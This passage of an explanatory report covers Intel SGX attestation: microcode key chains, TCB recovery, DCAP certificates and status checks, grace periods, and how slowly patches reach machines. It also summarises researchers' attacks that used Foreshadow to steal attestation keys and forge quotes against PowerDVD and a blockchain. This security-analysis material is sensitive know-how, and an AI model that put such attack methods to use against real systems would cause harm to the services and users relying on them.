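2. The microcode checks that the requested version is not above the current one. Since 3 is below 4, it accepts the request.
3. It applies F once to B(4), which gives B(3), and computes the old sealing key from that.
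4. The enclave decrypts the file, asks for the version 4 sealing key and seals the contents again under the new key.

As with Foreshadow, the attacker can still read old copies of the file and forge new ones. A careful developer would therefore move the data once and then have the enclave reject version 3 files. The enclave would still accept a file that the attacker replaced before the move.

The chain does not protect old keys from later breaks on the same chip. Suppose the hospital's file stays on disk, sealed at version 4, and another attacker captures B(7) some years later. Applying F three times to B(7) gives B(4), so this attacker can open the file even though nobody ever broke version 4.

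### How Intel recognises the patched chip

When an ordinary enclave is fixed, the chip computes a new sealing key for it. Only the chip uses that key, and nobody else has to approve it. A fix to the processor changes the provisioning key as well, and under EPID the machine then had to contact Intel to register a new attestation key. Intel had to be sure that this request came from the patched chip and not from someone who had stolen the old attestation key, since both could sign with it.

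Intel can tell them apart because it has its own copy of the chip's root provisioning key. The patent's chain starts from that key, which a diagram in the patent labels as known to Intel, so Intel can calculate what the chip will calculate. Continuing the example, registration at version 4 would go as follows:

1. Intel starts from its copy of the chip's root provisioning key, follows the chain to B(4) and computes the chip's provisioning key for version 4. It can do this before anyone has installed the update.
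2. The owner installs the new microcode and restarts the machine. The chip now computes the same provisioning key from its fuses.
3. Intel's provisioning enclave on the machine proves to Intel's server that it has this key.
4. The server certifies a new attestation key for version 4.

Intel identifies the chip by a key that did not exist on the machine before the update. The thief may have copied everything that version 3 could compute, but that did not include the version 4 provisioning key. Intel also does not have to send a new root secret over the network, because it and the chip have shared one since the chip was made.

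The exchange also proves a minimum patch level. A chip that has the version 4 provisioning key must be running version 4 or later, since microcode can compute the keys for older versions but not newer ones. An unpatched machine therefore cannot pass as patched. A patched machine could pass as unpatched, but this does no harm to a relying party.

A thief with the version 3 material can still pose as a version 3 machine and ask Intel to certify a key. In its 2015 slides, Intel set the goal of limiting an attacker to one certified key per version for each platform, so that a single theft does not yield an unlimited number of new identities. Any key the thief gets this way also carries the old version, so relying parties can refuse it.

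In the patent, the machine stores its old attestation key under a special sealing key that survives a change of owner. It uses the old key only to prove, during registration, that Intel has not revoked the platform. Without this proof, the owner of a revoked machine could escape the revocation by installing the next update. Intel does not rely on the old key to confirm that the chip is genuine.

According to Anati's 2018 lecture, a chip can prove that it has the right provisioning key in two ways. In one, the enclave uses a secret derived from the provisioning key, and Intel's server checks that secret against its own copy of the provisioning key. In the other, the chip signs with a key derived from the provisioning key, as it does with the PCK under DCAP, and the server that handles requests needs only certificates, not the chips' secrets.

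A manufacturer may not need to take part in every update. Stevens and Ruan's *System, Apparatus And Method For Independently Recovering A Credential* describes a device that stores a seed value and a signature based on running a function a set number of times. When the device gets new firmware, its security processor uses the seed and the firmware's version number to recover a credential for the new version on its own.

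### What has to hold

Raising the version number protects a chip's new keys only if its root provisioning key has not leaked. The chain starts with that key, so anyone who has it can compute the base key for every version, including versions that Intel has not released yet. This is true whether the key leaked from the chip's fuses or from Intel's database.

In the patent, Intel encrypts the secret before burning it into the fuses and builds the decryption key into the chip's circuits. This makes the secret harder to read with laboratory equipment, but all chips of the same hardware revision share the decryption key. When a researcher claimed to have extracted a key, Intel (2024) replied that the extracted value was still protected by this kind of encryption and that, even if decrypted, it would affect only that one machine.

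Old microcode must not be able to run under a newer version number. The version number determines where the countdown stops, so microcode that still had the version 3 flaw but counted as version 4 would reach B(4) and could leak it. Intel's 2015 slides assume that a hostile operator can choose which of Intel's signed microcode updates to install, and so can always go back to an old one. To protect the version number, the microcode in the patent writes its own number into a register and locks that part of it. The loaders of later components do the same for theirs. The version that attestation reports stays fixed until a restart, except on chips with a newer instruction for updating it, as Intel explained when it introduced that instruction.

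The patent's design is vulnerable at start-up, because even old microcode has to handle the root secret briefly before it can count down to its own version. The chain cannot protect the keys of later versions if a flaw in the old microcode lets an attacker read the secret before the countdown finishes. The key computation can itself contain mistakes, and Intel's list of flaws that required a recovery includes one called Microcode Keying.

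The chain also has to be long enough. At the maximum version, the microcode applies F zero times, so no newer base key is left for another update. A longer chain postpones this but adds work whenever the microcode steps down it, so Johnson and colleagues would set the maximum for each type of platform according to how often Intel expects to patch it and how fast it has to be. The ISVSVN has no such chain, and its 65,536 values are unlikely to run out.

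Intel's 21 recoveries cover many processor generations, and a given recovery may not affect a given chip, so you can't tell from the total how close any chip has come to its limit. In the patent, new products start at version 1, so with a maximum of 32, each chip could have its microcode version raised 31 times before it ran out of new keys.

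## How does a relying party learn that a machine is out of date?

When the hospital's server restarts with fixed microcode, its processor derives new keys, but the hospital cannot see this. The server's attestation key is still the one that Intel approved before the update. Anati warned in the 2018 lecture that a platform in this state "might be up to date, but 3rd parties won't know about it". Besides the update, the machine needs credentials that tie its new keys to its new patch level.

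Anati's slides show two problems with delay. The machine is open to attack until the operator installs the microcode fix. And if relying parties refuse the old version, honest users lose service until the machine has both the fix and the new credentials, because it can't prove it has the fix without them.

### A new group for each patch level

Every EPID quote included the number of the chip's group, and the group reflected the patch level. After an update, Intel's software on the machine had to start provisioning again so the chip could join the group for its new version. Anati noted in the 2016 talk that this required contacting Intel's provisioning server. A patched machine that could not reach the server stayed in its old group.

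According to Intel's specification, when a relying party submitted a quote, Intel's attestation service checked the signature, its revocation lists and the platform's patch level. It then returned a signed report with a single status, such as OK or GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE. The relying party could include a random number in its request so that nobody could pass off an old report as the answer. The service assessed only the platform, so the relying party still had to compare the enclave's measurement with the one it expected.

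The report on an outdated or badly configured machine could also contain a block of data for the machine itself. The relying party was supposed to forward this block to the program it was dealing with, so that Intel's software on the machine could determine what needed fixing. Without this information, the owner might not have known why the machine was refused.

Intel used a similar procedure for its management engine, a controller with its own firmware that works alongside the main processor. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* explains that firmware with a higher security version number moves the machine to a different EPID group, so the machine needs a new key. A background program gets the key from Intel's servers without any action by the user. The program needs an internet connection, and on a company network an administrator may have to configure a proxy first.

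Intel closed the SGX attestation service on 2 April 2025. It had limited access to the test version from 29 September 2024, according to Intel's *End of Life Announcement*. Intel said many of the products that used the service were no longer supported, and advised customers to move to DCAP or to Intel Trust Authority, a hosted service that checks attestations for them. A processor that supported only EPID could no longer prove its patch level to a relying party, even if its owner had kept it patched.

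### A certificate for each patch level

Under DCAP, which has no groups, a machine has a different PCK at each patch level, and Intel issues a separate certificate for each PCK. Each certificate contains a code for the processor type, 16 version numbers for the components that make up the CPUSVN, and the version of the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), which derives and uses the PCK. An operator can download the certificates for all of a machine's levels from Intel at once, or only the best one for the versions installed on the machine.

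The certificates contain no secrets, so the operator of an unpatched server could obtain one for the patched level, but the server could not derive the matching private key needed to use it. The relying party therefore takes the version numbers from the certificate and not from the quote, which someone could have signed with a stolen attestation key.

After an update, the PCE uses the new PCK to certify the Quoting Enclave's attestation key, and quotes then chain to the new certificate. Intel can prepare that certificate in advance for a machine with one processor. Processors in a multi-processor server share platform keys generated on the machine, and the operator may have to send Intel an updated registration file after a recovery that involves microcode. If such a server is still unpatched when the recovery begins, Intel cannot produce the new certificate, and its service returns "Not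 available" instead.

Operators can choose whether Intel keeps such a server's platform keys. If they register the server directly with Intel's registration service, Intel stores the keys. If they instead send the registration file with a request for certificates, Intel derives what it needs and discards the keys. The certificate shows which method applies.

Data centre operators usually don't want every server to contact Intel whenever it produces a quote, and some servers have no internet access. Intel therefore supplies software for a caching service that stores the certificates and other reference data on the operator's network. Intel (2023) describes three ways to fill the cache. The service can fetch data from Intel when a server first requests it, or when the operator registers a new server. If the cache has no internet access, an administrator downloads the data on another computer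 and copies it to the cache.

### How the comparison works

The certificate shows which versions a machine has, but not whether those versions are still good enough. Intel publishes that information separately in TCB Info, a signed file for each processor type. The hospital can use the same file for every server of that type.

TCB Info lists patch levels from newest to oldest. For each level it gives the 16 component versions, the PCE version, a status, a date and the security advisories that explain the status. Some entries also name the component, such as microcode loaded at start-up, and indicate whether the fix comes through the BIOS or the operating system. The whole file has an issue date, a date by which Intel will issue the next file, and a sequence number that rises when Intel updates its reference data.

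The relying party's software compares the certificate with this list, following an algorithm in Intel's documentation:

1. It reads the processor type from the certificate and finds the TCB Info for that type.
2. It starts at the top of the list and compares the certificate's 16 component versions with those of the first level. Each one must be equal or higher.
3. If all 16 pass, it compares the PCE version in the same way.
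4. If that passes too, it returns the level's status and stops. If any number is too low, it moves down to the next level and tries again.
5. If the certificate meets none of the levels, the platform's patch level is not supported.

A machine fails to meet a level if any one of its version numbers is too low, however high the others are. In the sample file that Intel publishes, two levels list the same 16 component versions and differ only in the required PCE version. The upper level requires version 11 and has the status UpToDate, while the lower one requires version 5 and is OutOfDate. A machine with PCE version 10 would therefore count as out of date, even if its microcode were current.

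The relying party also has to check the Quoting Enclave, whose version is not in the PCK certificate. Intel publishes another signed file for this, which lists the enclave's versions and their statuses.

### A server that passes and then fails

Suppose only three version numbers matter on the hospital's server: microcode version 4, start-up module version 2 and PCE version 11. The hospital has TCB Info number 12. Later, Intel discloses a flaw in the microcode, releases version 5 to fix it and issues TCB Info number 13.

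| Microcode | Start-up module | PCE | Status in TCB Info 12 | Status in TCB Info 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 11 | Not listed | UpToDate |
| 4 | 2 | 11 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

With number 12, the server's certificate meets the top level exactly. The result is UpToDate, and the hospital sends the key to the scans.

With number 13, the same certificate fails at the top level because 4 is lower than 5. The software moves down one level, where all three numbers are high enough, and returns OutOfDate. The server still has the same microcode, signing keys and certificate as the day before.

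The operator then installs microcode version 5, restarts the server and fetches the certificate for the new level. The server can now derive the matching PCK, its certificate meets the top level, and the result is UpToDate again.

Another server might have microcode version 5 but a start-up module still at version 1. Both upper levels require version 2 of the module, so the server can use only the bottom level's certificate, and the hospital sees a server with microcode version 3. The newer microcode doesn't raise the server's level until the operator updates the module.

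The caching service can leave a patched server in the position that Anati described. By default, it refreshes TCB Info and the revocation lists at 1 a.m. every day, but not the PCK certificates, which are long-lived and different for every machine. Intel tells operators to refresh the certificates of affected machines after a recovery. If the operator installs version 5 but forgets this step, the cache fetches TCB Info 13 overnight and keeps supplying the old certificate, so the patched server looks outdated to the hospital.

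On servers with several processors, this can happen even if the operator refreshes the certificates promptly. If the refresh comes before the microcode update, Intel returns "Not available" for the new level and the cache keeps supplying the best certificate it has. In the mode that fetches data on demand, the cache keeps requesting certificates from Intel until the set is complete. In the other two modes, an administrator has to repeat the refresh once the server is patched.

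An operator who does not want to patch would prefer the opposite mistake, in which the relying party keeps using TCB Info 12. The operator cannot alter the file without invalidating Intel's signature, but it can keep an old copy in its cache and give that to the hospital. The hospital can protect itself by downloading TCB Info directly from Intel, or by checking the file's dates and sequence number. Checking the dates alone is not enough, because in Intel's sample the next update is due 30 days after the issue date. A relying party that accepts any file until then could be using one that Intel replaced weeks earlier.

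### What each status means

TCB Info can give a patch level one of seven statuses. The last column of the table shows the nearest equivalent in the old EPID service.

| Status | Meaning | Old service |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the fixes that attestation currently requires | OK |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform is patched, but enclaves on it may need protective code of their own | SW_HARDENING_NEEDED |
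| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform is patched, but its settings may need changing | CONFIGURATION_NEEDED |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above | CONFIGURATION_AND_SW_HARDENING_NEEDED |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a required fix | GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks a required fix, and its settings may need changing | No separate status |
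| Revoked | Intel has revoked this level, and the platform is not trustworthy | GROUP_REVOKED |

The old service also had statuses for invalid signatures and for individual revoked keys. Under DCAP, the relying party's own software checks the signatures and the certificate revocation lists, and rejects the quote if either check fails.

A fully patched machine can get a result other than UpToDate because of its settings. Intel says affected processors get ConfigurationNeeded if hyper-threading is on, the integrated graphics unit is on, or software can change the processor's voltage. The operator can clear the status by changing the setting. The comparison uses only version numbers, so a setting can affect the status only if it changes those numbers.

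The machine's operator cannot clear the SWHardeningNeeded status. Intel assigns it for flaws, such as Load Value Injection, that the enclave's developer has to work around. Intel's reference data do not show whether an enclave has the necessary mitigations, so hardened and unhardened enclaves on the same machine get the same result.

Processors affected by MMIO Stale Data or ÆPIC Leak have both problems. They get ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded with hyper-threading on, and at best SWHardeningNeeded with it off. If the hospital accepted only UpToDate, it would reject all of these processors, including those that run a properly hardened enclave.

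The hospital can identify hardened enclaves by asking the developer which builds include the mitigations and accepting only those builds' measurements. If the developer raised the ISVSVN when adding the mitigations, the hospital can instead check who signed the enclave and require at least that version, since the quote contains both. Either way, the hospital relies on the developer or its own audit of the code, not on Intel's status.

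### What the version numbers leave out

An UpToDate status covers only fixes that Intel enforces through attestation. Intel considers a fix enforced only if attestation can detect whether it is present and gives a different result when it is missing. An advisory whose fix does not meet that test does not change the status, and neither do flaws that nobody has reported to Intel.

The status also applies only at the moment of the check. In the example, the server went from UpToDate to OutOfDate although nothing on it had changed, and the hospital learned this only because it compared the certificate with a new file. A relying party that attests a machine only at enrolment would have missed the change.

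The result also depends on Intel publishing correct reference data. In May 2025, during recovery 19, the data Intel published for early adopters was too strict. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice on Intel's customer forum, Scott_R_Intel attributed the error to an oversight. Some machines needed new microcode for one of the flaws, and loading it through the operating system should have been enough. Intel's data gave the best result only to machines that had received the microcode through a BIOS update, so operators who had installed an adequate fix got a worse status than they should have. Data that was too lenient would be more dangerous, because relying parties would accept machines that lacked the fix and would have no reason to investigate.

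### Intel reports and the relying party decides

An out-of-date status does not stop a server from running enclaves or signing quotes, and the relying party decides whether to trust it with a secret. Under the old service's specification, GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE meant that Intel had not identified the platform as compromised and so had not revoked it. The relying party had to judge whether the machine was good enough for the data in question.

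DCAP moved more of the work to the relying party, which can run the comparison itself with Intel's signed files and open-source software. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists keeping such decisions in-house and not depending on a single point of verification among the reasons to choose DCAP. A company that does not want to run its own checks can use a service such as Intel Trust Authority, but it still has to decide which results to accept.

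Accepting only UpToDate would be the simplest rule. Intel's *Platform TCB*, a guide for users of Trust Authority, warns that other results are common after a recovery, because cloud companies need time to patch all their machines. It suggests that relying parties may have to accept an outdated status within well-defined limits, and gives sample rules for doing so:

- Accept only machines whose patch level carries a date no earlier than a chosen day.
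- Accept a machine if its status is acceptable, or if its patch level is less than seven months old.
- Accept a machine only if every security advisory that applies to it is on an approved list.

The seven-month rule accepts a recently outdated machine whatever the flaw, so it treats a leak of attestation keys the same as a minor bug. It also accepts the statuses ConfigurationNeeded and SWHardeningNeeded. A hospital that copied the sample unchanged would accept servers with hyper-threading on, although Intel does not consider Foreshadow fully mitigated for SGX on such machines.

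A rule based on advisories can distinguish a serious flaw from a trivial one, but someone has to read each advisory and judge whether it matters for the enclave in question. The rule also needs a complete list of advisories. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* reports that Intel's verification library could omit some TDX advisories during recoveries 18 and 20, although the statuses were correct. Intel fixed the library in late 2025.

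Two relying parties can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same quote. For example, Intel says a relying party may choose, at its own risk, to treat an out-of-date machine as current if it lacks only fixes for very minor flaws. Two relying parties can also get different statuses for the same machine on the same day, because Intel offers TCB Info in an early and a standard edition. The standard edition, which is the default, includes a grace period before a machine without new fixes is reported as out of date.

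## Why can a fix take months to count in attestation?

The grace period is one of several delays before a fix affects the status the hospital sees. Intel has to write the microcode, a board maker has to build it into a BIOS update, and the operator has to install that update and restart the server. Intel tightens its reference data on a separate schedule.

| Step | Who controls it | Known delay |
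|---|---|---|
| From a researcher's report to public disclosure | Intel | Seven months for Foreshadow, 21 for CrossTalk |
| From disclosure to a BIOS update with the fix | Board maker | Median of 25 to 125 days, depending on the maker |
| From the BIOS update to a patched machine | Operator | No public figures |
| From disclosure to a stricter default check | Intel | 12 months for recoveries 18 to 21 |

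Slow BIOS updates hurt honest owners. Grace periods spare those owners but put relying parties at risk, because a machine with a publicly known flaw keeps passing attestation. Van Schaik and colleagues could not measure how long owners take to install an update, because they could not read the BIOS versions of other people's computers. They suspect that many owners never install the updates.

### Microcode that protects a machine but doesn't count

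An operating system can load new microcode each time it starts, which spares the owner a BIOS update. On machines that used EPID, however, microcode loaded this way did not raise the version that attestation reported. Suppose the hospital's server has a BIOS with microcode version 4, and the fix is in version 5:

1. The server starts, and the BIOS loads version 4.
2. The processor derives its SGX keys for version 4.
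3. The operating system starts and loads version 5.
4. An enclave asks for a quote. The processor is now running version 5, but its keys and version number are still those of version 4.

The server may be safe from the attack after step 3. Once Intel required version 5, its attestation service would still return GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, because the result depended on the server's keys. To change the result, the owner needed a BIOS that loaded version 5 in step 1.

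An enclave that ran under version 4 may already have leaked its secrets, and loading version 5 does not undo the leak. Intel (2021), in a paper on updating machines while they run, explains that an enclave is only as secure as the oldest microcode that ran it or created something it relies on. Attestation therefore reports the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine started. The key chain in Intel's patent would have the same effect, because microcode that arrives after the countdown to version 4 cannot compute the key for version 5.

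Intel's paper describes the processor recording its microcode version when software first uses SGX after a restart, a little later than the cut-off van Schaik and colleagues give. If so, an operating system that loads the microcode before any enclave starts can still raise the version. Intel now accepts this method for some fixes, provided the operator restarts the machine. According to van Schaik and colleagues, Windows loaded its updates too late during start-up for this to work.

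Other fixes work only if they are in the BIOS. In its advisory INTEL-SA-00738, Intel said that operators could load the new microcode through the operating system, but that this would not fix the SGX flaw. It also warned that a system with SGX enabled would hang if its BIOS did not include the update. Operators therefore have to wait for the board maker's BIOS update before they can fix the flaw and prove through attestation that they have done so.

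### How long board makers took

Van Schaik and colleagues measured this wait by downloading every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The makers' release notes were inconsistent and often unhelpful, so the researchers searched the update files directly for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first to fix one of six SGX flaws on a particular product.

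The median time from public disclosure to the fix was 52 days across the six makers, ranging from 25 days for HP to 125 for Lenovo. Individual products varied widely, with some makers shipping the fix before the flaw became public and others taking many months.

These figures probably make the process look faster than it was. The researchers counted only updates that contained the relevant microcode, so products that never received a fix do not lengthen the medians, and they did not estimate how many such products there were. They also had to trust the upload dates on the makers' websites. Some makers had deleted old updates, which could make a fix look later than it was, and the researchers could not always tell whether they had extracted all the microcode from a file. Some of the delay came from Intel rather than the board makers. Intel released its fix for the flaw behind CacheOut three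 months after acknowledging the problem.

The researchers also timed microcode updates whether or not they fixed a security flaw. They measured the delay from when a new version first appeared in any maker's BIOS update. The median delay for Intel processors was 61 days. HP and MSI were the fastest at 37 days, and Lenovo was the slowest at 329. The median for AMD processors was 98 days, so slow BIOS updates are not limited to Intel. Makers shipped security fixes faster than other microcode.

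Ordinary software fixes arrive sooner. Van Schaik and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which developers had released a fix by the day of disclosure for 78.8% of vulnerabilities. Van Schaik and colleagues also checked when Microsoft released microcode through Windows for six SGX flaws. It did so on the day of disclosure for two of them, after 7 days for another, and after 50, 83 and 83 days for the rest. One Windows release can serve computers from every board maker. On an EPID machine, the Windows update could stop the attack, but it didn't improve the machine's attestation status.

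### The 2022 flaws

Intel can also delay a recovery by continuing to report unpatched machines as trusted. It did this in 2022 for the flaws behind ÆPIC Leak (also called the xAPIC flaw) and MMIO Stale Data. Van Schaik and colleagues date the official disclosure to 9 August 2022, and they found that affected machines still had trusted status two months later. For machines using EPID, Intel planned to carry out the recovery by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure.

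During that time, a machine could be vulnerable to a published attack and still pass attestation. The researchers used such a machine to obtain the master decryption key of the Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX for privacy. After they reported this, Intel brought the recovery forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms, 112 days after disclosure. The recovery for popular servers and desktops did not come until January 2023.

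The earlier dates suggest that at least part of the original delay was a choice. In another postponement that year, Intel moved enforcement of the fixes in its product update 2022.1 from 19 July 2022 to a target of 18 April 2023. It cited feedback from partners and functional problems on some of the affected products, but said these problems did not make the security fixes less effective. Owners could therefore install effective fixes, but for up to nine more months relying parties could not insist on them through attestation.

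### A patched server that stayed out of date

After Intel enforced the 2022 fixes, some operators found that having the right microcode was not enough. *TCB_OUT_OF_DATE despite TCB recovery*, a post by CLauverjat on Intel's customer forum, describes a Dell server with a third-generation Xeon Scalable processor. Attestation still reported the server as out of date, although it was running microcode revision 0x37b and CLauverjat understood from Intel's documentation that 0x375 was enough.

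The user modified the verification software to show the version numbers in the server's certificate. The Provisioning Certification Enclave was at version 11, but Intel's TCB Info required 13. The first of the 16 component versions was 4, and an Intel moderator in the same thread said the latest value was 7. So the server was running new microcode with a certificate for an old patch level.

A BIOS option called SGX factory reset solved the problem. After a restart, the server had new SGX keys and the status SWHardeningNeeded, which the user had expected to be the best available result. The reset also destroyed the server's sealing keys, so any data its enclaves had sealed became unreadable. The user had stored nothing important there, but a hospital that kept the only copy of a key in sealed storage would have lost that key and everything encrypted with it.

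In a document that the user quoted, Intel had warned of a known problem with installing the ÆPIC Leak patch on this processor generation. Machines that loaded one microcode release at start-up and then went through the recovery procedure could end up with SGX disabled. The user suspected a connection but could not confirm it, because SGX on the Dell server had kept working. Other machines evidently had the same symptom as the server, since Intel's *Encountered Error*, a support article last reviewed in August 2023, describes it and recommends installing the latest BIOS and then doing a factory reset.

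### Raising the version on a running machine

Cloud companies have another reason to dislike the BIOS route. They promise their customers that servers will be available almost all the time, and every restart counts against that. In its 2021 paper, Intel introduced a processor instruction called EUPDATESVN, which raises the attested version without a restart. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The operator loads the new microcode on all of the processor's cores.
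2. The system software blocks any new use of SGX. It may have to suspend or shut down virtual machines that use it.
3. It closes every enclave and marks all pages of the enclave page cache, the memory reserved for enclaves, as unused.
4. It executes EUPDATESVN. The processor checks that the cache is empty, generates a new key for protecting enclave pages that move out to ordinary memory, and sets the CPUSVN to match the microcode it is now running.
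5. The enclaves start again and can attest at the new version.

The enclaves have to close because any that ran under the old microcode might already have leaked secrets. If one kept running and produced quotes at the new version, a relying party could not tell that it had started under the old one. *x86/sgx* (Reshetova, 2025), the description of a change to Linux, says that when an SGX-related microcode update arrives, all running enclaves and SGX's internal encryption keys are assumed to be compromised. Intel's own enclaves have to close too, since a single page in use makes the instruction fail.

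A hostile operating system gains nothing by skipping steps. The processor itself checks that the cache is empty, and if the operating system never executes the instruction, the machine keeps its old version. But enclaves must either seal the data they need before they close or get it from the relying party again afterwards.

Intel's paper does not explain how the chip obtains the key material for the new version after start-up. In the patent's design, the old microcode blocks access to the root secret before any enclave runs. A chip that can move to a newer version while running presumably has to keep that secret, or a newer key from the chain, somewhere that updated microcode can reach. If so, a serious enough flaw in the old microcode might expose it. Updating a running chip would then be slightly less safe than restarting it with a new BIOS, but the public documentation neither confirms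 this nor rules it out.

Linux took more than four years to support the instruction, which Intel had built into processors from the Ice Lake generation onwards. An early set of patches from 2022 would have forcibly closed all running enclaves after every successful microcode update. *Enable automatic SVN updates for SGX enclaves* (Reshetova, 2025) rejected this as too disruptive, because few microcode updates change the security version. Under the newer design, Linux tries to raise the version when the first enclave on the machine starts. If an operator loads new microcode and then closes every enclave, the next one to start triggers the update. On a server where at least one enclave is always running, the version does not change.

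Hansen (2025) asked on 1 December 2025, in *x86/sgx for 6.19-rc1*, for the code to be included in the next release of Linux. Torvalds accepted it in *Merge tag 'x86_sgx_for_6.19-rc1'*, making Linux 6.19 the first release to include it. In earlier releases, Hansen explained, people who updated their microcode had to reboot before their enclaves could attest to the update.

Some fixes still need a BIOS update, even with EUPDATESVN. Intel's list of recoveries shows how each fix must be loaded on each processor. Recovery 18, in November 2024, covered three flaws that affected third-generation Xeon Scalable servers. The operating system could load the fix for one of them, but the other two needed a new BIOS. A server has to meet every version number in a patch level, so its operator had to install the BIOS update. Recovery 19 had only one fix for these servers, and the operating system could load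 it.

Intel's reference data for recovery 19 was too strict, which removed this advantage for a while. Scott_R_Intel announced a correction for 8 August 2025, almost three months after the recovery began, and at first it covered only some of the affected processors. Operators then had to fetch new certificates for their machines to benefit.

### Early and standard data

A relying party using DCAP can choose how soon Intel's new requirements apply. When its software requests TCB Info from Intel, it can set the "update" parameter to "early" or "standard". Early data include a recovery's requirements from the day of public disclosure, while standard data include them 12 months later. If the software does not set the parameter, Intel supplies standard data.

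Intel's calendar gives these dates for the last four recoveries, with the dates for recovery 18 from an older version of Intel's page:

| Recovery | Early data | Standard data | Covers SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 | Yes |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 | Yes |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | Yes |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 | No, only TDX |

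Suppose the hospital's server has a flaw addressed by recovery 20, and its operator installs no updates. With early data, the hospital's software reports the server as OutOfDate from 12 August 2025. With standard data, it reports the server as UpToDate until 12 August 2026, so the server passes the default check for 365 days even though the flaw is public.

The period can be longer than a year. A relying party that checks only the expiry date of TCB Info could accept an old copy for about 30 more days after the switch, bringing the total to about 13 months. The flaw may also have been public before the early data arrived. Intel's list dates the product updates behind recovery 18 to September and November 2024, but even the early data arrived only in November. If a flaw became public in September, an unpatched machine would have kept passing the default check for about 14 months.

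Recoveries can also overlap. Between 12 August and 12 November 2025, standard data did not yet include the requirements of recoveries 18, 19 or 20. A server could lack the fixes from all three and still get UpToDate from a default check.

Relying parties can also request the data for a particular recovery by its number, according to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. In October 2025, for example, a hospital could have requested the data for recovery 19. It would then have refused servers without recovery 19's fixes while giving operators more time to install those from recovery 20.

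Whether a server passes attestation can also depend on which service checks it. Intel's hosted service, Trust Authority, applies each new recovery as soon as Intel publishes it, according to Intel's *Platform TCB*. A server could therefore fail Trust Authority's check on the day of disclosure, while a company that ran its own checks with the default setting would accept the same server for another year.

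The standard data has included the requirements of recovery 20, the latest on the calendar that covers SGX, since 12 August 2026. It does not yet include those of recovery 21, so in December 2026, ten months after disclosure, a TDX server without recovery 21's fixes still passes a default check. In an advisory of 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) described a flaw in Xeon 6 processors with TDX that could disclose information. Intel released new microcode and said it was planning another TCB recovery, but gave no date.

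### Is a year too long?

Intel introduced grace periods when SGX still relied on EPID. In an article, Intel explains that a service often had no control over its users' machines and did not know which ones they were. If Intel had marked unpatched machines as out of date on the day of disclosure, a service could have lost a large share of its users at once, including many who had not yet had a chance to update. The BIOS survey found that 52 days after disclosure, a typical board maker had released the fix for only half of the products that would eventually get it.

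The old attestation service could apply only one policy to everyone. Some software companies wanted a longer grace period, others wanted a shorter one or none, and some wanted it to depend on the service they offered. Intel chose a period that most of them could accept. Later it also let companies request the new results from the day of disclosure.

DCAP removed that constraint, since each relying party can check quotes by its own rules. Yet Intel's default grace period has become much longer. Intel's article gives an earlier delay of about six to eight weeks. In the blog post *Act now* (2025), Jethro Beekman of Fortanix writes that valid versions of TCB Info used to be at most six weeks apart. For the March 2024 recovery, he reports, Intel kept outdated data valid for up to six months after disclosure, and for the November 2024 recovery it allowed 12 months. Beekman considers this much longer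 than the normal time for installing security updates.

Beekman's main objection was that the customer could not detect the delay. TCB Info files carry a sequence number, but relying parties had no signed list of the latest numbers. An operator could leave its servers unpatched for a year by supplying the older file, which was validly signed and had not expired, and the customer's software would report that all was well. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of the current numbers. Relying parties can now reject a file whose number is too low if they add that check to their software. Fortanix sells a product that already includes the check, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. But Intel's own calendar confirms the 12 months, and the new list addresses the weakness Beekman described.

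A large cloud company needs time to test an update, move its customers' work and restart many servers, and it may first have to wait for a new BIOS. But neither the 52-day median nor the slowest maker's median of 125 days justifies a whole year. A year would mainly help owners of products whose fixes arrive very late, and operators who take many months to install an available fix.

With early data, a relying party learns on the first day that a server lacks a fix, and can still give the operator time by accepting the server for a while. Intel's verification library reports the date of the server's patch level and the number of the reference data, so a company can set a different limit for each enclave. The hospital might allow 60 days for an enclave that counts appointments and none for the one that decrypts scans. With standard data, patched and unpatched servers both come back as UpToDate,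 and the hospital would have to compare the version numbers in their certificates to tell them apart.

The default matters most for relying parties that never change it. If Intel made early data the default, a company whose software accepts only UpToDate would lose access to every unpatched server on the day of disclosure, and might not know why. Intel says it allows grace periods because of this risk of denying service to a large share of users. With standard data as the default, the company unknowingly keeps sending secrets to vulnerable machines. The company would notice an outage and could end it by relaxing its rule, but it cannot take back a leaked secret.

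## What stayed exposed in real services?

To test the practical effects of such leaks, van Schaik and colleagues attacked a Blu-ray player and a blockchain, two commercial products that relied on SGX. The player's vendor accepted out-of-date machines. The blockchain checked that each machine was safe from known flaws, but Intel's service still rated a vulnerable machine as trusted. The researchers obtained the central secrets of both products and informed Intel and the two operators.

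### A player for out-of-date machines

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC. AACS2, the copy-protection scheme on these discs, encrypts the films, and a player needs secret keys to decrypt them. PowerDVD had to download these keys at least once from CyberLink's server, which sent them only after checking a quote from an enclave on the customer's PC. The enclave then had to keep the keys secret from the PC's owner.

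PowerDVD's customers were home users, many without technical knowledge. If CyberLink's server had accepted only machines with trusted status, these customers would have had to install a BIOS update by hand after each serious flaw. Some older processors could no longer reach that status at all, and the need for SGX already ruled out many PCs. The server therefore also accepted machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE.

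Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from a Skylake Core i7 that still lacked the 2018 fix. They then ran CyberLink's enclave code as ordinary software and used the key to sign a quote stating that the real enclave was running. The server accepted the quote and sent the disc keys. With these keys and a modified copy of VLC, an open-source video player, the researchers played an unaltered disc on a Linux machine without SGX.

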